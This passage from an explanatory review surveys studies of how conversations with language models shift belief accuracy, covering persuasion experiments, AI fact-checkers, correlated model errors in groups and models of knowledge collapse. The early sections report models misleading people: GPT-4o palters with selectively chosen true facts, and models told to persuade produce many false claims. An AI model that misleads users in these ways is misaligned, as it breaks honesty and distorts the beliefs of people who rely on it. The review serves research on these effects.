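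Promotion therefore changed what people believed much more than what they were willing to publish. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful when a false post could damage their reputation. This caution could limit how much misled people mislead others, although nobody published anything, and people may be less careful on a real platform.

### Misleading people with true statements

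GPT-4o still raised belief a little when instructed to be accurate, although few of its supporting claims were false. It could select suggestive facts and leave out their context. Philosophers and psychologists call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression.

A simple calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose there are twelve relevant facts about a theory. Three are each twice as likely to hold if the theory is true, and nine are each twice as likely to hold if it is false. A reader who starts at even odds and learns all twelve should end up at odds of 2³ to 2⁹, or 1 to 64, which is a probability of about 1.5%. If the model mentions only the three favourable facts, and she takes them as a fair sample, she reaches odds of 8 to 1, or 89%. (The calculation assumes that the facts are independent.)

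A test that checked each statement separately would give the three-fact answer full marks. To catch the problem, a test would have to compare the overall impression the answer leaves with all the evidence. The reader could ask for the strongest case against the theory, but she would first have to suspect that something was missing.

Costello and colleagues found some evidence that selection works in practice. In the quarter of promotion conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three experiments, close to the averages for all promotion conversations. However, the researchers didn't assign people to these conversations at random. Theories with more true facts in their favour would tend to produce both accurate conversations and larger changes in belief.

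The results for the four leading models also suggest that false claims don't explain why a conversation persuades. Claude raised belief the most, even though about 41% of its claims were false, compared with more than 80% of Gemini's and Grok's. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of false claims.

### Persuasion and accuracy in political conversations

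*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) was a much larger test of how accuracy relates to persuasion. Nearly 77,000 UK adults discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them to agree with it. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in agreement, on a 100-point scale, between these people and a control group.

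They also extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations. A model with web search scored each claim from 0 to 100 for accuracy, and claims scoring above 50 counted as accurate. On a sample of claims, its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate.

The best predictor of persuasion was the number of checkable claims. Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence made them more persuasive than just telling them to be persuasive (10.6 points versus 8.3), but it also made them less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with this instruction, compared with 78% with other instructions.

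The table shows what happened to persuasion and accuracy when the researchers changed the model or its instructions in other ways.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the reply that a second model predicts will persuade most (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
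| Replacing the August 2024 GPT-4o with the March 2025 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling a Llama model to use fabricated information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

Persuasion and accuracy usually moved in opposite directions, but training on earlier persuasive conversations made the models more accurate and no less persuasive. Telling a model to make things up made it produce more false claims but did not make it more persuasive. Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, they found no evidence that conversations with more false claims were more persuasive.

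False claims therefore look more like a by-product of persuasion than its cause. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model pushed to produce more facts eventually runs out of reliable ones and starts using weaker material. If so, a developer could make a model more accurate without making it less persuasive, for example by training it to stop when it has no more good evidence.

In the average condition, the model made 5.6 checkable claims per conversation, of which 16.0%, or about one, were inaccurate. In the conditions that the researchers identified as most persuasive, it made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7%, or between six and seven, were inaccurate. It also made about three times as many accurate claims in those conversations as in the average condition.

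The experiments don't show how many of the false claims people believed. They measured agreement with political positions, such as a view on taxation, and most such positions can't be scored as correct or incorrect. A change of opinion could reflect good evidence, bad evidence or both.

An update can make a model both less accurate in conversation and more influential, as happened with GPT-4o. A benchmark of short factual questions might not detect this change, because the model doesn't have to produce two dozen claims to support an assigned position.

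### When the model acts as a fact-checker

A fact-checker has to judge a claim instead of defending one. In the best-known early experiment, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true (*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, 2023; published in a journal in 2024). Some participants saw a verdict from ChatGPT 3.5 under each headline, some could click to see it, some saw checks written by people, and a control group saw only the headlines. Half of the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the other half said whether they would share it.

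ChatGPT judged false headlines much more accurately than true ones. It correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it labelled three as true and four as false, and was unsure about 13. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the data, puts ChatGPT's overall accuracy at 52% if "unsure" counts as wrong.

The study measured discernment, the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false ones. Discernment was 4.5 points lower among people who always saw ChatGPT's verdict than in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% interval −10.0 to 0.9). Fact-checks written by people raised discernment by 18.1 points, mostly because readers believed more of the true headlines.

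ChatGPT's verdicts made beliefs less accurate in two situations. Belief in true headlines fell by 12.8 points when ChatGPT labeled them false, and belief in false headlines rose by 9.1 points when its verdict was uncertain. The first estimate comes from only four headlines and the second from only two, so they may depend on the particular stories.

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested much better fact-checkers on 705 Americans. The two chatbots ran on GPT-5.1, searched the web and cited sources. One had a left-leaning persona and used left-leaning news outlets, and the other had the right-leaning equivalents. Participants rated their trust in eight recent headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each one with a chatbot, and rated it again. In the first experiment everyone used both chatbots, and in the second participants chose one.

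The chatbots correctly labelled 85% to 91% of false headlines and 80% to 91% of true ones. The table shows the average change in trust for the first experiment, then the second.

| Chatbot's verdict | Trust in true headlines | Trust in false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.93, +1.09 | −0.78, −0.85 |
| Wrong | −0.96, −1.02 | +0.45, +0.27 |
| "Unverifiable" | −0.63, +0.19 | −0.49, −0.66 |

Wrong verdicts on true headlines hurt people's judgment about as much as right verdicts helped it. On false headlines, wrong verdicts moved people somewhat less than right ones did.

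The first experiment's figures allow a rough estimate of how much users gain from a more accurate checker. Changing a verdict from wrong to right raises average trust in a true headline by 1.89 points and lowers it in a false one by 1.23 points. Ten more right verdicts per hundred would therefore raise average trust in true headlines by about 0.19 points and lower it in false ones by about 0.12 points. This assumes that people would respond to a more accurate checker in the same way, which the researchers didn't test.

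Politics made little difference to how people updated their trust in headlines. They responded to both chatbots, though true headlines from the other side of politics gained less trust when a politically distant chatbot confirmed them. When people could choose, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one, which was slightly less accurate. By the same rough estimate, choosing the right-leaning chatbot would leave a reader's trust in true headlines only about a tenth of a point lower.

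### Why the two fact-checking results differ

The newer chatbots were far more accurate on true headlines, which explains part of the difference. If people in the 2026 experiments had received ChatGPT 3.5's verdicts and responded to each kind of verdict as they did to the newer chatbots' verdicts, ChatGPT 3.5 would have lowered their average trust in true headlines or barely changed it (a change of between −0.46 and +0.08 points).

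But their trust in false headlines would have fallen by about 0.8 points, because the old checker judged 90% of those correctly. DeVerna and colleagues found no such drop. Participants must have responded less to correct verdicts, so the checker's accuracy can't fully explain the result.

He and colleagues suspect that live conversation, web search and more recent headlines all contributed. Hackenburg and colleagues' results support the role of live conversation, since a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than a written message from the same model. The study design probably mattered too. The 2026 participants rated each headline before and after a required conversation, and some may have changed their rating because they thought the researchers expected it. DeVerna and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing separate groups.

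A checker's accuracy on true claims matters because people ask about true claims as well as false ones. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 24,439 posts on the social network X that users had asked its chatbot, Grok, to check. Grok rated 40.0% of them true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and gave no verdict on the rest. These are Grok's own verdicts, but a second AI system gave a similar balance between true and false on a sample.

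### How long the effects last

Most of these experiments measured beliefs within minutes. Neither fact-checking experiment shows whether people remembered the verdicts a week later. Costello and colleagues misled some participants but, as ethics required, corrected their beliefs before they left.

The best evidence of a lasting improvement comes from an earlier experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (*Science*, 2024), in which conversations with a model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Changes in political opinion seem to fade more. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained.

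Having a correct belief about one claim doesn't necessarily help people judge the next one. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry et al., 2025) followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with a GPT-4o chatbot that could search the web, and judged them again. They then judged new items without help. The researchers had already removed the items that the chatbot got wrong, so its advice was about as accurate as it could be.

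People's accuracy on the items they discussed rose by about 21 percentage points. When they started with the wrong answer, they changed it in 81% of conversations. But their unaided accuracy on new items at the end of a session was 15.3 points lower in the fourth week than in the first session, almost entirely because they missed more fakes. Their accuracy at the start of a session, before any help, fell by 6.8 points, which could be chance.

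The decline is weak evidence that the chatbot damaged people's judgement, because the study had no group that did the same tasks without AI. Tiredness, boredom or harder items in later sessions could also explain the decline. The evidence that people did not improve is stronger, since they showed no sign of having learned to spot fakes themselves after three sessions of accurate, detailed explanations. Someone who uses an accurate checker may hold truer beliefs about the headlines she checks but be no better at judging the many she doesn't.

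## What happens to the accuracy of groups

Juries, medical boards and electorates act on their members' collective beliefs. A better model could make every member of such a group more accurate and still make the group less accurate, because a group's accuracy also depends on whether its members make the same mistakes.

Suppose *N* people estimate a quantity, such as the heating value of coke. The estimates are unbiased, each person's error has variance *v*, and any two people's errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

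*v*(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) / *N*

As an illustration, with 100 people, independent errors and *v* = 1, the variance of the average is 0.01. Suppose they all consult the same model, which halves each person's error variance but raises the correlation between their errors, ρ, to 0.3. The variance of the average becomes 0.5 × (1 + 99 × 0.3)/100, or about 0.15, which is 15 times as large. It would fall below 0.01 only if ρ were below 1/99, or about 0.01.

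The example is an extreme case because it starts from fully independent errors. People read the same newspapers and textbooks, so their errors are already correlated. If the correlation starts at ρ₀, halving *v* makes the group more accurate as long as the new correlation stays below 2ρ₀ + 1/(*N* − 1).

| Group size | Highest ρ at which the group still gains, starting from 0 | Starting from 0.2 |
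|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.40 |

In a large group, the variance of the average is close to *v*ρ, the part of the error that members share. Averaging already removes mistakes that differ from person to person, so a model that corrects only those makes the average almost no more accurate. The average improves if the model corrects mistakes that many people make, and gets worse if the model introduces a new shared mistake.

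If everyone copies one model, the group becomes exactly as accurate as the model. The group loses accuracy only if it was previously more accurate than the model.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

People could avoid sharing errors by consulting different models, but only if the models' own errors differ. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested this on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for every question. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made no real difference. By the formula above, three forecasters with that correlation are worth about 1.2 independent ones. (Spiro puts it at 1.3.)

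The figure of 0.77 overstates how far the models share mistakes. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0). Two forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads make identical "errors" on every toss, although neither has made a mistake. Some of the correlation must come from events that nobody could have predicted. Spiro compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but those come from earlier research on different questions.

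Tests with definite answers avoid this problem, and they also show shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on two public leaderboards and found that pairs of models often chose the same wrong answer. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If 15 models were each right only 70% of the time but made independent errors, their majority would be right about 95% of the time.

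The finding most relevant to benchmark gains is that more accurate models agree more in their errors, which suggests that *v* and ρ move in opposite directions as models improve. Crowds won't necessarily do worse, because two models that are each wrong on 5% of questions can both be wrong on at most 5% of them, however similar they are.

Shared errors also make agreement between models weaker evidence that they are right. Suppose a user asks five models yes-or-no questions, and each model is right 80% of the time. All five will be wrong on 0.03% of questions if their errors are independent, but on 20% if they always give the same answer. A unanimous answer looks the same to the user in both cases.

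Disagreement among models can also mislead users. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often a user would see independent models disagree. With 20 models that are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, but at least two models dissent in 61% of cases. A user who took any such split as a sign of doubt would distrust a majority that is almost always right. Sasahara and colleagues leave it to future experiments to find out how users respond.

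### Whether the models' errors have reached human forecasters

Spiro also looked for signs that the Metaculus crowd had absorbed the models' errors. For each of 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first forecast after 1 February 2023.

The crowd moved towards the models' forecasts, but it would have moved that way anyway as news came in, because the models' forecasts tended to be closer to the actual outcome. After allowing for this, the crowd moved about 0.2 percentage points towards the models' forecasts for every 10 points of difference between those forecasts and its own earlier one (95% interval −0.3 to 0.7). The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of this size, so it can't rule out a small influence, but it is evidence against a large one.

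ChatGPT had been available for only about two months, so it had little time to influence the forecasters. Anyone who consulted it then was using an older model than the three in the study. Metaculus forecasters are also experienced, and the site combines their forecasts with a median, which a few people copying a chatbot would barely move. Copying could also have made their forecasts much less accurate, since the crowd's Brier score was 0.084 and the best of the three models scored 0.161 (lower is better).

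### Committees of medical trainees

People's errors became less alike in an experiment where they had AI help with a task they could also judge for themselves. In *Tool and tutor?* (2026), He, Li and colleagues taught 336 medical trainees at a Chinese hospital to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. Each trainee attended a workshop and then classified 30 scans as malignant or benign. Some had AI help during the workshop, some while classifying the scans, some during both and some not at all. The AI, a specialised classifier, was right on 25 of the 30 scans.

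The trainees worked alone, so the researchers simulated groups by forming every possible committee of three within each condition and taking the majority diagnosis as the committee's answer. Only the individual accuracies were measured directly, and the committee results leave out any effect of discussion.

| AI help | Individuals | Committees of three | Committees if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
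| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| In the workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| While classifying only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

Committees improved in every condition with AI help. Help while classifying reduced the accuracy that committees lost through shared errors from 5.1 points to 2.3. Help only in the workshop raised this loss slightly, to 6.4 points, perhaps because everyone learned to look for the same features, but the gain in individual accuracy outweighed the extra loss.

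Without AI help, a trainee who misread a scan made the same mistake as an average of 47 of the other 83 people in the group. With AI help while classifying, the average was 26. It fell partly because there were fewer mistakes. If mistakes had been spread evenly across the scans, the average would still have fallen, from about 27 to about 20. But the excess over an even spread also shrank, from about 20 people to about 5, so the mistakes became more varied.

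The likely explanation is that unaided trainees tended to misread the same deceptive scans, and the AI corrected many of those mistakes without replacing them with its own. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, trainees who had help only while classifying rejected it 67% of the time. In a second experiment, He and colleagues gave trainees help on the first 15 scans and then took it away. On the remaining scans, simulated committees of these trainees were right 93.2% of the time, compared with 82.1% for committees of trainees who had never had help.

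### When most people adopt the same wrong answer

A chatbot's errors may spread further, because its users often have no scan to look at. A vote makes a group more accurate than its typical member if most members get the question right, and less accurate if most get it wrong. When the model is wrong, the effect of voting therefore depends on whether *r*, the chance that a person ends up right in that case, is above one half.

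The medical search experiment by Kim and colleagues shows how *r* can cross that threshold. The AI got half the questions wrong, and on those questions, seeing its plain answers cut people's accuracy from about 65% to 33%. The table shows what would happen if people responded the same way to a model that was right on 90% of questions.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 76.6% | 83.0% |
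| Majority of 3 | 85.9% | 89.3% |
| Majority of 101 | nearly 100% | 90% |

The AI makes individuals and small committees more accurate but makes the large crowd less accurate, because a large majority now repeats each of the model's errors. The calculation overstates the unaided crowd's accuracy because it assumes that people answer independently and that all questions of each kind are equally hard. In reality, an unaided crowd would also get some questions wrong because of popular misconceptions, and the AI could help a crowd a great deal on those.

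When a model improves, a crowd that repeats all of its errors gains as much accuracy as the model does. If the model's accuracy rose from 90% to 95%, the accuracy of a majority vote among 101 people would also rise by 5 points, while a single person's would rise by less than 3.

### Asking people and the AI separately

A group can keep its errors varied by collecting people's answers before they see the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* tests a simple version of this. A person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen either answer breaks the tie. The result is the same as a majority vote of two people and the AI, but the second person judges only the disputed cases.

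The researchers applied this rule to ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. In all ten, it was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases. Nobody used the procedure live, so the result assumes that people would judge just as carefully if they knew someone else might settle the case. The comparison is also between two people and one, and a fairer test would give the advised person a second opinion too.

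The rule does better than advice because people often keep their own answer even when the AI is right. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time, while an independent tiebreaker sided with it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the rule did 11.9 points worse than advice, because the tiebreaker often made the same mistake as the AI. When the AI was right, the rule did 10.4 points better. On these averages, the rule does better than advice whenever the AI is right more than about 53% of the time.

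That may not carry over to chatbots, whose users adopt answers far more readily. The rule also limits what a group can gain from a better model. If each person is right with probability *p* and all errors are independent, the rule's accuracy is

*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*a*

where *a* is the AI's accuracy. Pass-through is therefore 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than one half, since the AI decides the outcome only when the two people differ. If people are right 60% of the time and the AI 90%, the rule is right 79% of the time, and the group would do better to copy the AI.

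Mixed groups can still be useful when people and models make different mistakes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes an earlier study by Abels and Lenaerts in which mixed groups of 2 to 16 members outperformed all-human and all-model groups. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) found that groups of different models became more accurate by deliberating, while groups of copies of one model did not.

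### A truthful bot in a social network

People also choose whom to listen to, and a model could change those choices. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,265 people in live sessions of 10 to 28, around the time of the 2024 US presidential election. In each of three rounds, participants rated how much they believed a political statement on a five-point scale and gave their reasons. They then saw three other responses, rated the statement again, and chose three accounts to follow from a list of six.

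In the control group, all the responses came from other participants. In the treatment group, one came from a bot running on GPT-4o mini, which tailored its argument to the participant's likely tastes in news and rhetoric. The researchers gave the bot the correct answer every time.

Ratings moved towards the truth by an average of 0.35 points with the bot and 0.10 without it. (One table in the paper has these figures reversed.) About 70% of people who saw the bot followed it at least once, and over half of those followed it in all three rounds.

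Proma and colleagues also report that people with the bot chose more accurate humans to follow. On a scale where 0 is most accurate and 4 is least, the humans they followed averaged 1.55, compared with 2.02 in the control group. This comparison favors the bot group because the researchers excluded the bot by dropping the most accurate account each person followed. For someone who followed the bot, that left two ordinary participants, but for someone in the control group it removed the most accurate of three humans. If ratings were spread evenly over the scale and people followed accounts at random, this alone would produce at least about two thirds of the difference.

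The experiment measured changes in ratings and choices about whom to follow in real people, not simulations. But it doesn't show accurate beliefs spreading from person to person, because participants with the bot heard from it directly. It also can't show what happens to a model's mistakes, because this bot never misjudged whether a statement was true.

For the spread of mistakes there is so far mainly theory. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, model a society where people pass errors to one another and developers train new models on what people write. People take a share μ of their information from AI and the rest from each other. Resharing multiplies errors by α, and checking or forgetting removes a share δ in each period. It follows from their two basic equations that errors die out if

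(1 − δ)(α(1 − μ) + μ) < 1

and grow if the left side is above 1. Errors can therefore grow only if α is greater than 1, meaning that resharing amplifies them. Bos and Bosi do not estimate α from data, so the model can't tell us which side of the line any real society is on.

In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues also study AI systems that learn from the people they inform. They prove, again within a mathematical model, that learning gets worse on at least one subject when a single global system replaces several specialised ones, each trained on local or topic-specific data.

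### When accurate advice discourages learning

So far, we have assumed that the group's members draw on a fixed stock of knowledge. Accurate AI could reduce that stock, because people who get good answers have less reason to learn. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this with five main assumptions.

1. A good decision needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the case is worthless without general knowledge.
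2. Effort to learn about a case also adds a little to general knowledge, which the whole community shares. Each person's contribution is too small to benefit her noticeably, so she ignores it when deciding how hard to work.
3. General knowledge goes out of date unless people keep adding to it.
4. AI gives advice about the particular case but adds nothing to general knowledge.
5. Each generation lives for one period and chooses the effort that suits it best.

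People gain more from working to understand a case when they already know the subject, and less when AI advice supplies much of what they would have found out. Better AI therefore helps each generation with its own decisions, but people make less effort to learn, which leaves the next generation with less general knowledge.

In symbols, *X* is the precision of general knowledge, *e* is effort, and τ is the precision of the AI's advice. General knowledge in the next period is

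*X*′ = 1 / (Σ² + 1/(*X* + λ*Ie*))

where Σ² measures how fast knowledge goes out of date, *I* is the number of people who pool what they learn, and λ is how much their effort adds. The table works through an example with invented values: Σ² = 0.1, *I* = 10, λ = 1 and an effort cost of *e*²/2. (The other constants are also 1, and a decision pays off only if the person gets both parts right.) It shows where the community ends up in the long run.

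| Precision of AI advice (τ) | Effort | Right about the case | Right about general knowledge | Right about both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 0.19 | 72% | 94% | 68% |
| 2 | 0.04 | 92% | 82% | 76% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 97% | 67% | 65% |
| 8 | 0.0005 | 99.7% | 37% | 37% |

Compared with having no AI, this community does better with a moderately accurate AI but worse with a very accurate one. The AI's advice about cases would still score higher on a test with each row down the table.

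Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, making AI advice more precise always lowers long-run welfare beyond some level of precision. When the elasticity of effort is above four, so that a 10% fall in the reward for learning cuts effort by more than a third, a community's general knowledge can shrink to nothing and stay there. With such elastic effort, this happens to every community if AI advice is precise enough.

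In the model, better pooling of what people learn always helps. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the MIT centre that published the model, describes a more controversial remedy, in which regulators would first suspend such AI while general knowledge recovered, then permanently cap its accuracy.

### Objections to the model

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, accept that people may learn too little because they ignore the benefit to others, but make five objections to the model. Perhaps the most serious is that AI does add to general knowledge, contrary to the fourth assumption. They give the example of AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures any biologist can use. AI could also help people write up what they have learned, so that less effort yields more shared knowledge.

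In one extension of their model, Acemoglu and colleagues assume that AI produces a fixed amount of general knowledge in each period. Knowledge then never falls to zero, but more precise advice still reduces it. The assumption of a fixed amount is weak, because a developer who makes an AI better at advising on individual cases will often make it better at discovery too. If discovery improves fast enough, general knowledge could grow even as people's effort falls.

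The second objection is that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort. Doctors and lawyers have to train whether or not a machine answers well, so their effort may barely respond. This is a good argument against the trap, but not against the loss from very precise advice. Welfare still falls in the table above, which uses an elasticity of one, far below four.

Kallel and El Louadi also object that the model leaves no room for new kinds of knowledge, such as skill in working with AI, and that people have raised similar alarms since Plato warned about writing. They concede that AI may differ from earlier tools because it can do the reasoning as well as store the results. Their last objection concerns the remedy rather than whether the problem exists. They argue that no company would choose to make its product less accurate, and that governments would struggle to agree on a cap.

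In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins disputes the fifth assumption. Real generations overlap, so older people can pass on what they know. People also differ in how much they like to learn, so enthusiasts may keep learning when the rewards fall. Robbins argues that including these two facts in the model would change its main results about stability.

The best evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi cite a 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which found that activity fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar platforms where people had less access to it or less use for it. Programmers may have stopped working problems out, or they may have moved that work to private chats and company documents. Either way, fewer answers are public,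 but only the first explanation would mean that people are learning less.

Kallel and El Louadi suggest testing whether AI advice gets worse as shared knowledge shrinks, which they call the model's most distinctive prediction. In the original model's equations, however, the precision of AI advice is constant. The advice stays accurate but becomes useless because people no longer know enough to apply it. A better test would measure what people in heavily AI-assisted fields know about their subject and what they still contribute to it in public.

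### What a test of individuals cannot detect

Suppose that with either of two models, each user answers 80% of questions correctly. Users of the first model all miss the same questions, while each user of the second misses a different set. Any test that scores users one at a time would rate the two models equally, but a majority of 101 users would be right 80% of the time with the first model and almost always with the second.

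Researchers could often measure this difference from existing data. When several participants have answered the same questions with the same model, researchers can count how often they made the same mistake and simulate committees from their answers, as He and colleagues did. Real discussion is harder to simulate because members may persuade one another or defer to whoever sounds most certain.

Testing people one at a time also can't show whom they will choose to listen to, or whether a mistake spreads or dies out as they repeat it. Experiments on live networks can, but the one described here lasted three rounds and used a bot that was always right. Making the bot occasionally wrong would show whether its errors spread as far as its correct answers.

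The slowest effects are still only theoretical. No experiment has followed a language model's errors through a population and back into the training of its successor, or measured whether accurate advice reduces what a community knows. An afternoon-long experiment can't detect either effect, because in the theoretical models the losses fall on later users, who inherit the errors earlier users wrote down and the gaps in what they learned.
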